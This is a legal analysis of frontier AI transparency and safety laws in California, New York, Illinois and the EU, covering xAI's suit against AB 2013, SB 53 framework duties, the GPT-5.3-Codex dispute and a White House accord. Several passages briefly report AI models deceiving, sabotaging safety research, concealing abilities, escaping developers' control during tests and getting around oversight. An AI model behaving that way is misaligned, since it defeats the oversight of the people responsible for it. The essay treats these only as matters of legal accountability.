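Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued California's Attorney General on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI claimed that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation, compelling it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and enforcing a law too vague to follow. The day after suing, xAI published a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets.

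On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's claim too general. According to PPC Land, the company had argued that differences between datasets matter to competitors, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. xAI also conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping data.

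xAI came closer on free speech. Bernal treated the summaries as probable commercial speech because they help people choose between products. California therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The judge found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but the company needed to show that it was likely to win. He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, noting that the law lists its topics and that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

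xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replied that the company still had not identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief it filed in support of the law, arguing that the public needs this information and that the law does not appear to burden xAI unduly.

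*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI's case at the November 18, 2026 hearing and cited recent rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The court had published no decision by November 28. The trial court has paused its proceedings, but **developers must still comply with AB 2013**.

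Supporters of the law compare its summaries to an ingredient label. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, argue that the law requires only general descriptions, not trade secrets. Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without apparent difficulty. This is decent evidence that a developer can publish some kind of summary without revealing trade secrets, but weaker evidence that the summaries fully comply, since the state may still find them too vague.

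The appeal concerns xAI's own information and whether to suspend the law for now. The Ninth Circuit could rule for either side without deciding whether a developer must name its licensors, so the ruling may not help a publisher with a secret licence.

### When forced disclosure takes property

The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. A trade secret can lose all its value once competitors can read it, so a law that forces a company to publish one may count as a taking.

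The Supreme Court's leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given federal regulators health and safety data to sell pesticides, and it objected when Congress let the regulators disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court held that trade secrets are property, but Monsanto's rights depended on the legal guarantees in force when it submitted the data.

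| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| From then until September 30, 1978 | An express promise to protect trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | Notice that regulators could use and disclose the data | No |

A company that submitted data after the 1978 change knew the terms and received permission to sell a pesticide in return. Even for the middle period, the Court did not block the law, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterward.

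*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is more favorable to companies. Massachusetts required cigarette makers to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients, ranked by weight, and allowed officials to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. The First Circuit held the law unconstitutional. The judge who wrote the lead opinion reasoned that the companies had guarded their recipes carefully, that publication would destroy these trade secrets, and that permission to keep selling a lawful product was not a fair exchange for them. However, the judges in the majority did not all agree on the reasons, and the decision does not bind California courts.

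A later Supreme Court case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), suggests that *Monsanto*'s reasoning is limited to dangerous products. The Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for a farmer's property. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous products and information on their dangers. SB 53 resembles the pesticide law in *Monsanto* because it requires information about catastrophic risks from the product itself. AB 2013 resembles it less, since its summaries mainly help consumers compare ordinary products.

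This gives xAI a reasonable argument that *Monsanto* does not defeat its claim. Mondaq also notes that AB 2013 covers systems built before the law existed, when developers had no notice that they would have to describe their data. But xAI still has to identify an actual secret and show that a high-level summary would reveal it. The ingredient lists in *Reilly* were far more specific than a description such as "licensed newspaper archives".

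SB 53 causes few problems for a developer's own trade secrets, because the developer may redact them. A supplier would have a stronger claim if the state forced the developer to publish the supplier's toxin method, because the supplier did not release the model and got no permission from California in return. Its claim would be strongest if it had shared the method before SB 53 existed, and weaker if it had signed the contract in 2026, knowing that the developer had to publish summaries of its tests.

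Courts prefer to read a statute in a way that avoids a serious constitutional problem, which is another reason to interpret SB 53's exception for compliance with "any federal or state law" as covering a supplier's trade secrets. This argument does not apply to a partner's merely confidential information, such as a meeting date or an embarrassing test result, because that information is not a trade secret that publication could destroy.

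### How the European Union weighs secrecy

Article 3(2) of the EU Trade Secrets Directive addresses the circular argument about trade secrets by making a disclosure lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. A supplier therefore cannot sue a developer for misappropriation when the AI Act required the developer to give a document to the AI Office. Contract claims are separate, but they would be subject to the rules on mandatory law described earlier.

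The AI Act then restricts what officials may do with the document. Article 78 requires them to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information "of a natural or legal person", which covers a supplier as well as the developer. Unlike SB 53's redaction clause, it also covers confidential business information that is not a trade secret. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must delete it when they no longer need it.

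In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained how to resolve a dispute over a claimed trade secret. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated the customer's credit as too weak. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced it, refused to explain fully, citing its trade secrets.

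The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, though not necessarily to the algorithm. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret of the company or a third party.

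The case was about data protection, so it does not decide what a developer must publish under the AI Act. But its method differs sharply from California's, where the developer makes the first decision about what to redact. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) gives a reason to prefer outside review. It argues that nobody should accept trade secrecy claims at face value, because companies can use them to hide poor decisions as well as to protect innovation. It also recommends giving different audiences different amounts of information, as the Court did when it let an authority see more than the customer.

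Judges who review a request for disclosure may still refuse it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines 24 American proceedings over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA evidence. Judges declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. People who need a secret to prove their case often cannot explain why they need it until they have seen it. In one of the exceptions, a New Jersey case, the defense could point to a similar program whose code had revealed a hidden design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt, but it knew about that flaw only because a court in an earlier case had ordered disclosure of that program's code.

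The *Dun & Bradstreet* method partly avoids this problem, because the company has to show the disputed information to the authority or court before anyone decides whether the customer may see it. An official can then compare the information with the company's reason for withholding it. California's Attorney General could make the same comparison for a redacted safety report, but only after obtaining the original.

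## When the law makes a company follow its own safety framework

A transparency law can require a developer to follow its own policy, though an internal policy does not excuse breaking the law. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The legislative digest that CalMatters reproduces omits "comply with", so someone who reads only the digest could miss this duty.

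Suppose a developer's framework promises two weeks of pathogen tests before every release, but the developer releases a model after one week. It has failed to comply with its own framework, even though SB 53 does not require two weeks of testing or even this particular test. Under the penalty section reproduced by Public.Law, only the Attorney General can sue for the resulting penalty of up to $1 million.

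The developer can still change the promise. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification" it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The section does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification. Cutting the tests from two weeks to one would surely be material, and "two weeks delayed our releases" would probably suffice as a justification if it were the true reason.

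The law also sets few requirements for how strict a framework must be, so the developer chooses most of the standard that the state later enforces. It lists ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and risks from internal use, and requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. According to the digest, an earlier version of the bill would have required a protocol describing testing procedures and other matters "in specific detail". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

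### Omissions, departures and false statements

A developer can break these rules in three independent ways: by leaving required content out of its framework, by departing from the framework, or by misstating its compliance.

A framework that never mentions the developer's internal use of its models omits required content, and the developer can be fined for failing to publish a "compliant document". The framework would be harder to challenge if the company stated in it that it considers the risks of internal use on a case-by-case basis, because that describes an approach, though an uninformative one.

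Whether a developer has departed from its framework depends on what it does. If it skips a promised test, it has broken the law even if it honestly announces this on its website.

SB 53 bans any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. For a large developer, the ban also covers statements about implementing and complying with its framework. A statement is exempt only if it was reasonable and made in good faith, so an executive who sincerely believes the tests took place but never checked may have no defense.

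This exemption applies only to statements. SB 53 has no equivalent for an incomplete framework or a departure.

| What happens | Incomplete framework? | Departure? | Unlawful statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework omits internal use | Yes | No | Not on that ground alone |
| The developer skips a promised test and admits it | No | Yes | No |
| The developer skips the test and reports that it ran | No | Yes | Yes |
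| The developer runs the promised test but hides an alarming result | No | Not necessarily | Yes, if the omission is materially misleading |
| An outside laboratory invents the results, and the developer publishes them with no reason for doubt | No | Probably | No, because of the good-faith exemption |

The developer in the last row would have a sympathetic case. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court could set it very low, but the text provides no clear way to excuse the departure altogether.

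The section also does not specify how to count violations. If a developer releases one model without three promised safeguards, the state could argue for three violations and a maximum penalty of $3 million, while the developer would argue that one release is one violation.

### New York, Illinois and the EU Code

The three state laws use almost the same words for the duty to comply, the 30-day rule and the good-faith exemption. By contrast, a company takes on framework duties under the EU's Code of Practice by signing it.

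| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | When the company signs |
| Required description | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them | Detailed list of contents |
| Material changes | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Send updates to the AI Office within five business days |
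| Maximum fine for a departure | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None under the Code itself |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires detail that may matter outside New York. Most developers will presumably publish a single framework for all states. Any specific promise they add to satisfy New York then becomes enforceable in California, because SB 53 penalizes a departure from any part of the framework. A developer could publish a vaguer version for California, but people would then ask which version its staff follow.

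The text published by the Illinois General Assembly delays the duty to write and follow a framework until 2028, but not the rule against false statements. A developer that makes a false statement in 2027 about its compliance with its existing California framework could therefore face a penalty in Illinois. The Illinois penalty for departing from a framework also has no separate start date, so the state might try to impose it in 2027. The better reading, though, is that a developer cannot violate the duty to follow a framework before that duty begins.

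The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois approach to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. The comparison fits the publication rules better than the duty to follow the framework. Securities law does not generally penalize a company just for abandoning a plan it described honestly, but the frontier AI statutes penalize a developer that departs from its framework without first changing it.

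Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU Code promise to adopt and implement a safety framework and to give the AI Office the full text. They also send the Office a report on each model, which must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing other models (quoted in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

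A signatory that breaks its framework does not automatically owe a fine, because fines are for violations of the AI Act. But the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a company that ignored its framework would lose its simplest way of showing that it does so. The Commission can also go further than the states, by finding that a company faithfully followed its framework but still did not do enough to reduce the risk. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General could not penalize a developer merely for having a weak framework if the framework was complete and the developer followed it faithfully.

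### Which document governs

| Situation | What governs | How sure the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| The framework is stricter than the statute | The framework | Very sure |
| The framework lets the company relax safeguards if rivals do | The framework, including that exception | Fairly sure, if the company meets the exception's conditions |
| An unpublished policy is looser than the framework | The published framework | Very sure |
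| An unpublished policy is stricter than the framework | The published framework | Fairly sure |
| The company publishes a change just before a release | The new version | Fairly sure |
| The company adopts a change before a release but publishes it afterward | Unclear | Unsettled |
| A contract requires delivery before a promised test can finish | The framework for the release, the contract for the cost of delay | Moderately sure |

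If a company commits in its framework to report critical safety incidents to California within five days, a report on the tenth day meets the state's 15-day limit but breaks the framework. A framework that allowed 30 days would not extend the state's deadline.

The duty probably covers only promises about catastrophic risk, because the state laws define a framework as protocols for managing that kind of risk. If the same document also promises how a chatbot will talk to teenagers, breaking that promise would probably not violate the duty, though it might still violate consumer law.

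OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company's main document on severe risks, contains an exception of the second kind. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to remain more protective than the other developer.

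A company that uses such an exception properly is following its framework. If it lowers its safeguards without acknowledging the change, it is departing from the framework, regardless of what its rivals have done. It should also treat a lasting reduction in safeguards as a material modification and publish it with a justification, because the exception cannot override the 30-day rule.

A broader exception, such as "we may depart from this framework when competition requires it", would be less clearly lawful. The state could argue that a framework with this exception no longer describes how the developer applies safeguards and so doesn't comply. No court has decided how little a framework can commit a developer to and still comply.

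An unpublished policy is easier to deal with when it is looser than the framework. If the framework requires two weeks of tests and an internal memo allows engineers to stop after one, an engineer who follows the memo puts the company in breach. If the company has publicly said that it complied, the memo would also make it hard for the company to claim good faith.

If an unpublished memo sets a stricter policy, such as three weeks of testing, a two-week test still satisfies the published framework. The state could argue that the statutory definition covers "documented" protocols without mentioning publication, so the memo might be part of the framework that the company should have published. That argument is reasonable, but it would make every cautious internal checklist a source of liability. It is much stronger if the published framework refers to the memo or depends on it.

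When a developer changes its framework close to a release, it may be unclear when the new version takes effect. Suppose a developer decides on June 1 to cut its tests to one week, releases a model on June 8 and publishes the new framework on June 25. The developer could argue that the 30-day publication period makes sense only if a change can take effect before it is published. The state could answer that SB 53 requires a company to publish the same framework it complies with, so the old version was binding until June 25. The developer's argument fits the 30-day rule slightly better, but the state's fits the Act's purpose.

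The transparency report could decide the matter in practice, because the developer must publish it by June 8. If the report states that the developer followed its framework and does not mention the unpublished change, readers will assume that the developer ran two weeks of tests, and the statement will probably be misleading. Publishing the change on June 7 would avoid the problem, even if the release was obviously the reason for it, because SB 53 imposes no waiting period. But a change made after the release cannot cure an earlier departure from the framework.

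A contract can also clash with a framework. Suppose the developer has promised a customer a new model by June 8, but the tests its framework requires will not finish until June 15. The developer can amend its framework without anyone's permission, so this is not strictly a conflict. A court would still be very reluctant to order a release that broke the current framework. It would probably be more willing to make the developer pay for late delivery, since the developer wrote the framework, agreed to the date and could have started testing earlier.

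### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

A public dispute over these rules began within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI called this a "precautionary approach" in its launch post (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

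OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes some of the safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and set up automated monitors that send high-risk traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. These measures mainly protect against people who misuse the model.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) gives deceptive behavior, sabotage of safety research and concealment of abilities as examples of such misbehavior. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

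OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It also said its tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so the tests were only proxies.

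Critics disputed both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, given that a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

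To defeat the allegation on its merits, OpenAI would have to be right about what its framework meant and show that it had properly assessed the model's autonomy. Under California contract law, courts can interpret wording that remains ambiguous against the party that wrote it. A framework is not a contract, but the same reasoning applies fairly well because only OpenAI could have made the text clearer. OpenAI could object that a court should not penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule. This is usually a good objection, but it is weaker when the company wrote the rule.

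OpenAI would gain little from also arguing that it never found the model to be High and only treated it that way. The system card says the treatment activated "the associated safeguards", so the dispute would still be about which safeguards those were.

OpenAI has a stronger position on the autonomy question. If its framework left the decision to expert judgment, a court would probably ask whether the experts had made a genuine assessment, not whether they had reached the right answer. It would still want to see how they dealt with the predecessor's benchmark scores.

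A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident" it complied with SB 53. If that confidence was honest and reasonable, the good-faith exemption would protect the statement even if OpenAI had misread its framework. But the exemption would not protect the release itself if it departed from the framework.

The clarification in the safety report may only have explained what the framework already meant, in which case OpenAI had changed nothing. If it instead narrowed the requirement, it was probably a material modification, and OpenAI had until about March 7 to publish the modified framework with a justification. The public facts make the allegation plausible but don't prove it.

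The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed. The lack of public action is not a finding that OpenAI complied, since prosecutors can drop a case or never open one for many reasons.

### California's later case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) shows that the department had served a subpoena on October 1 and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

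A central allegation in the California Attorney General's suit is that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) explains that the state relies on a ban on "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Under that ban, the state can use a broken policy as evidence of deception without proving that the policy was part of a frontier AI framework. Even an unpublished rule can therefore be relevant if it contradicts what the company told the public.

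General law also offers stronger remedies than SB 53, whose penalty section provides only for fines. The Associated Press reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

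California did not consider the Hugging Face attack reportable under SB 53, but the law's framework duty can apply even when its reporting duty does not. A framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If a developer promised in its framework to isolate and monitor dangerous models during tests, failing to do so could violate SB 53.

### Whether binding promises become weaker promises

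The duty to comply may give companies a reason to promise less. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every specific promise in a framework exposes the company to a penalty if it breaks that promise.
2. A vague promise, or none, carries less risk, because the law sets few minimum standards.
3. Companies choose their words partly to limit legal risk.
4. Companies will therefore publish weaker frameworks than they would if their promises were not binding.

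The first premise is true, but the penalty is small. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes just over $500 million, and far less for the leading developers. But a fine too small to discourage bold promises may also be too small to make companies keep them, which weakens this reply. Bad publicity or a wider lawsuit by the state would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

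The second premise is mostly right about California. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor, under which a company adopts a plan of its choice, communicates honestly about it and changes it as needed. New York's demand for detail will raise that floor somewhat. Vague wording also has risks. OpenAI had to defend the GPT-5.3-Codex release partly because its framework could be read in more than one way. A company that promises exactly two weeks of tests can prove it kept its word with dated records.

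Companies think about liability when they write their safety frameworks, as the third premise assumes, but they also want to attract customers and staff. Charnock and colleagues, writing about disclosures on internal models, suggest that a developer may improve its practices to look "best in class" beside its competitors. This motive is weakest when every competitor is cutting back on those practices.

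Even if the conclusion is correct, the public is not necessarily less safe. A company that promises six safeguards and keeps them all may be safer than one that promises ten and drops five when they become inconvenient. An ambitious promise still has some value even if breaking it carries no penalty, because employees and journalists can quote it back to the company.

The companies' revisions give mixed evidence on whether the threat of legal penalties leads them to weaken their frameworks. OpenAI added its exception for rivals' conduct in April 2025, months before SB 53 became law on September 29, so fear of the new penalties is an unlikely explanation. Google DeepMind expanded rather than weakened its Frontier Safety Framework that September, after the Legislature had passed the bill, adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and saying more about models that might resist human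 control.

Anthropic's conduct fits the argument better. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further than the law. In February 2026 it dropped the voluntary policy's promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Anthropic mainly cited competition, saying that one company pausing would do little good if others carried on, so legal risk may have had little to do with the change.

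A company that clearly identifies one document as its statutory framework could probably break a promise in a separate voluntary policy without incurring the penalty for departing from its framework. The state could argue that the voluntary policy also meets the statutory definition of a framework, since it too sets out protocols for catastrophic risk, but the company would have a good answer because it had identified another document as its framework. The company still could not lie about having kept the promise, because SB 53 bans false statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever the company makes them.

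## Voluntary commitments and agreements with governments

Besides following the statutes that apply to it, a developer can make safety promises by joining an industry pledge, agreeing to let a government test its models, or telling customers how carefully it works. These promises can add to its legal duties but cannot reduce them.

Suppose several developers promise to warn one another about dangerous incidents and to tell nobody else for 30 days. If one of them has a critical safety incident, it must still report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. An informal pledge cannot release a company from a duty it owes to the public, since even a binding contract cannot do that. A promise to do more than the law requires does not conflict with these laws. For example, a developer that has pledged to announce every serious incident within a week can file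 its reports and also make the announcement.

A pledge also does not override a contract. If a developer has publicly promised to release every outside evaluation in full, its biotechnology partner can still hold it to a confidentiality clause. The partner never agreed to the pledge, and an exception for disclosures required by law does not cover one that the developer only promised to make.

### How a promise gains legal force

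A state can sue under consumer-protection law over a promise that was never binding, because the claim is that the promise misled people. California makes this claim in its suit against OpenAI.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe about $200,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, and a million misled customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

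A state with no frontier AI statute can still sue an AI company under deceptive-practices law. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces such a suit, which accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive business practices.

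The wording of a promise affects how easily a state can prove deception. "We monitor every test" is a statement of fact that is false if the company leaves some tests unmonitored. "We will hire an auditor by December 31" concerns the future, so missing the date does not prove that the company lied. The state would have a case if the company never meant to hire one, since California's Civil Code treats a promise made without any intention of performing it as deceit. "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague to prove false.

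Securities law makes a similar distinction between aspirations and specific claims made to investors. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued after the company's chief executive resigned over breaches of its ethics code. The Ninth Circuit held that the code was aspirational and that publishing it was not a claim that executives were following it. A developer that told investors it had completed two weeks of tests before every release would be making a much more specific claim. The federal ban on misleading investors also covers private companies that sell shares.

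A contract can make a promise binding. When a hospital buys access to a model, for example, the agreement may require the developer to follow its published safety policy. The hospital can then sue if the developer breaks the policy. The developer could still weaken the policy later if the agreement refers to it "as amended from time to time", so a careful customer would attach a dated copy to the agreement.

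Governments can also bargain for promises. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the state's agreement with OpenAI on the company's restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions that OpenAI made to California and Delaware. In the group's view, the most important is a duty on directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. In return, the two states let the restructuring go ahead, which gives California a much better argument for enforcing the promises than if OpenAI had only made them in a press release.

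### Following a federal standard under SB 53

A statute can also give legal force to a standard that was previously optional. Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced by Counsel Stack, does this for incident reporting:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require reports to California.
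2. A developer that wants to follow the federal standard declares this to the office.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the section to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet that standard, it violates California law.

Suppose the office designates a federal guidance document, normally non-binding, that asks for reports within five days. A developer that chose to follow it and reported an incident on the eighth day would have broken California law, even though the state's ordinary limit is 15 days. The developer can revoke its choice at any time, and doing so before the fifth day would presumably restore the 15-day limit. The section does not address revocation on the sixth day, but a court would probably hold that the violation had already happened.

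Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) calls this option a safe harbor for larger developers, though the text makes it available to every frontier developer. It covers only the section on incident reporting, so a large developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports and send the state its summaries of risk from internal use.

California does not appear to have designated any federal standard. In May 2026, Cal OES's page on SB 53 reporting, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, directed developers to the state's own portal and mentioned no federal alternative. A developer would need to confirm that a later regulation has designated a standard before relying on this option.

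A change in California law could also end a designation. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that an expert panel convened by the governor recommended in November 2026 that developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours. If the Legislature adopted that limit, a federal standard allowing 15 days would probably no longer be equivalent, and the office would have to revoke the standard's designation.

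### What signing the EU Code of Practice secures

Until the EU publishes formal technical standards, its AI Act lets a provider rely on the Code of Practice to show that it meets its duties. A provider that does not sign the code has the same duties but must show another adequate way of meeting them.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Must comply with the AI Act | Yes | Yes |
| Way to demonstrate compliance | Following the Code | Other adequate means, which the Commission assesses |
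| Commission can investigate and fine it | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on the size of a fine | Commission must take Code commitments into account | No Code commitments to consider |
| Effect on American reporting duties | None | None |

Signing is therefore useful but gives no immunity. Under the Code, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A company also gets the benefit only for the chapters it signs. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

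The Code does not override a company's contracts, so a signatory could break a confidentiality agreement by giving the AI Office a document that the Code calls for but the Act does not require.

If a provider offers during talks with the Commission to reduce a systemic risk, the Act also lets the Commission make that commitment legally binding by formal decision and close the matter.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

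President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four things:

- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems;
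- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the one-page agreement is not legally enforceable. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The companies wrote that they were "committed to doing this" whether or not a law required it, but the quoted text sets no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement establishes no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can largely choose how strict a review it faces.

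According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories later agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal teams, hire the outside auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They also promised minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

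Missing these dates does not itself violate any frontier AI statute. But if a company announces on January 1 that it has hired an independent auditor when it has not, it could face a deception claim in any state and violate SB 53's ban on materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### When an Accord audit is confidential

The quoted text of the Accord does not require a company to publish its auditor's report or to keep it secret. Suppose an auditor confidentially tells a developer's board in March 2027 that a monitoring system failed for six weeks, and the developer releases a new model in April.

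California and New York do not require the developer to publish the auditor's report. But if the auditor's work formed part of a catastrophic risk assessment for the new model, the developer must disclose the auditor's role and the substance of the result in its transparency report. A contract that forbade this disclosure would conflict with both laws, and the laws would prevail. SB 53's exception for federal contracts would not apply, because the auditor is a private firm and the Accord is not a contract.

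The confidential report would also limit what the developer could say in public. If the developer's framework promised continuous monitoring, the six-week failure was probably a departure from it. Once the board had read the report, the developer could not claim in good faith that it had followed the framework throughout.

In Illinois, an Accord audit will not replace the compulsory one that begins in 2028.

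| | Accord audit | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Voluntary promise | Statute |
| Main question | Whether the controls work as intended | Whether the developer substantially complied with section 10 of the Act |
| Publication | Not mentioned in the quoted text | Summary and redacted report |
| Access to a partner's secrets under a strict contract | Only with the partner's consent | Yes, if reasonably necessary for the audit |
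| Penalty for having no audit | None under the Accord | Fine |

A developer could hire one firm for both jobs and ask for two reports, because the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of a combined report. Separate reports would keep the Accord findings private at first. However, the Illinois auditor could ask to read the findings if they were relevant to compliance, and would have to describe any material deviation they revealed.

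California's new rules for auditors may also apply to some Accord audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 an auditor must register with the state before it assesses controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so any monitoring the developer commits to in that framework is arguably such a control. A registered auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so a clause requiring it to destroy them after 30 days would conflict with the law.

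### Federal testing before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks developers to let the government test their most powerful models before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the review can begin up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and that the order rules out using the review to create a mandatory licence.

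Outsiders cannot easily tell which models the review covers or what standard they must meet. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order calls for a classified process to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model", a term that officials had to define by August 1. The government does not appear to have published the resulting framework.

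Developers also share information with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, as *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* describes. The center's predecessor announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and called them memoranda of understanding. It is unclear from that name whether the parties meant to create legal obligations, and the full agreements do not appear to be public.

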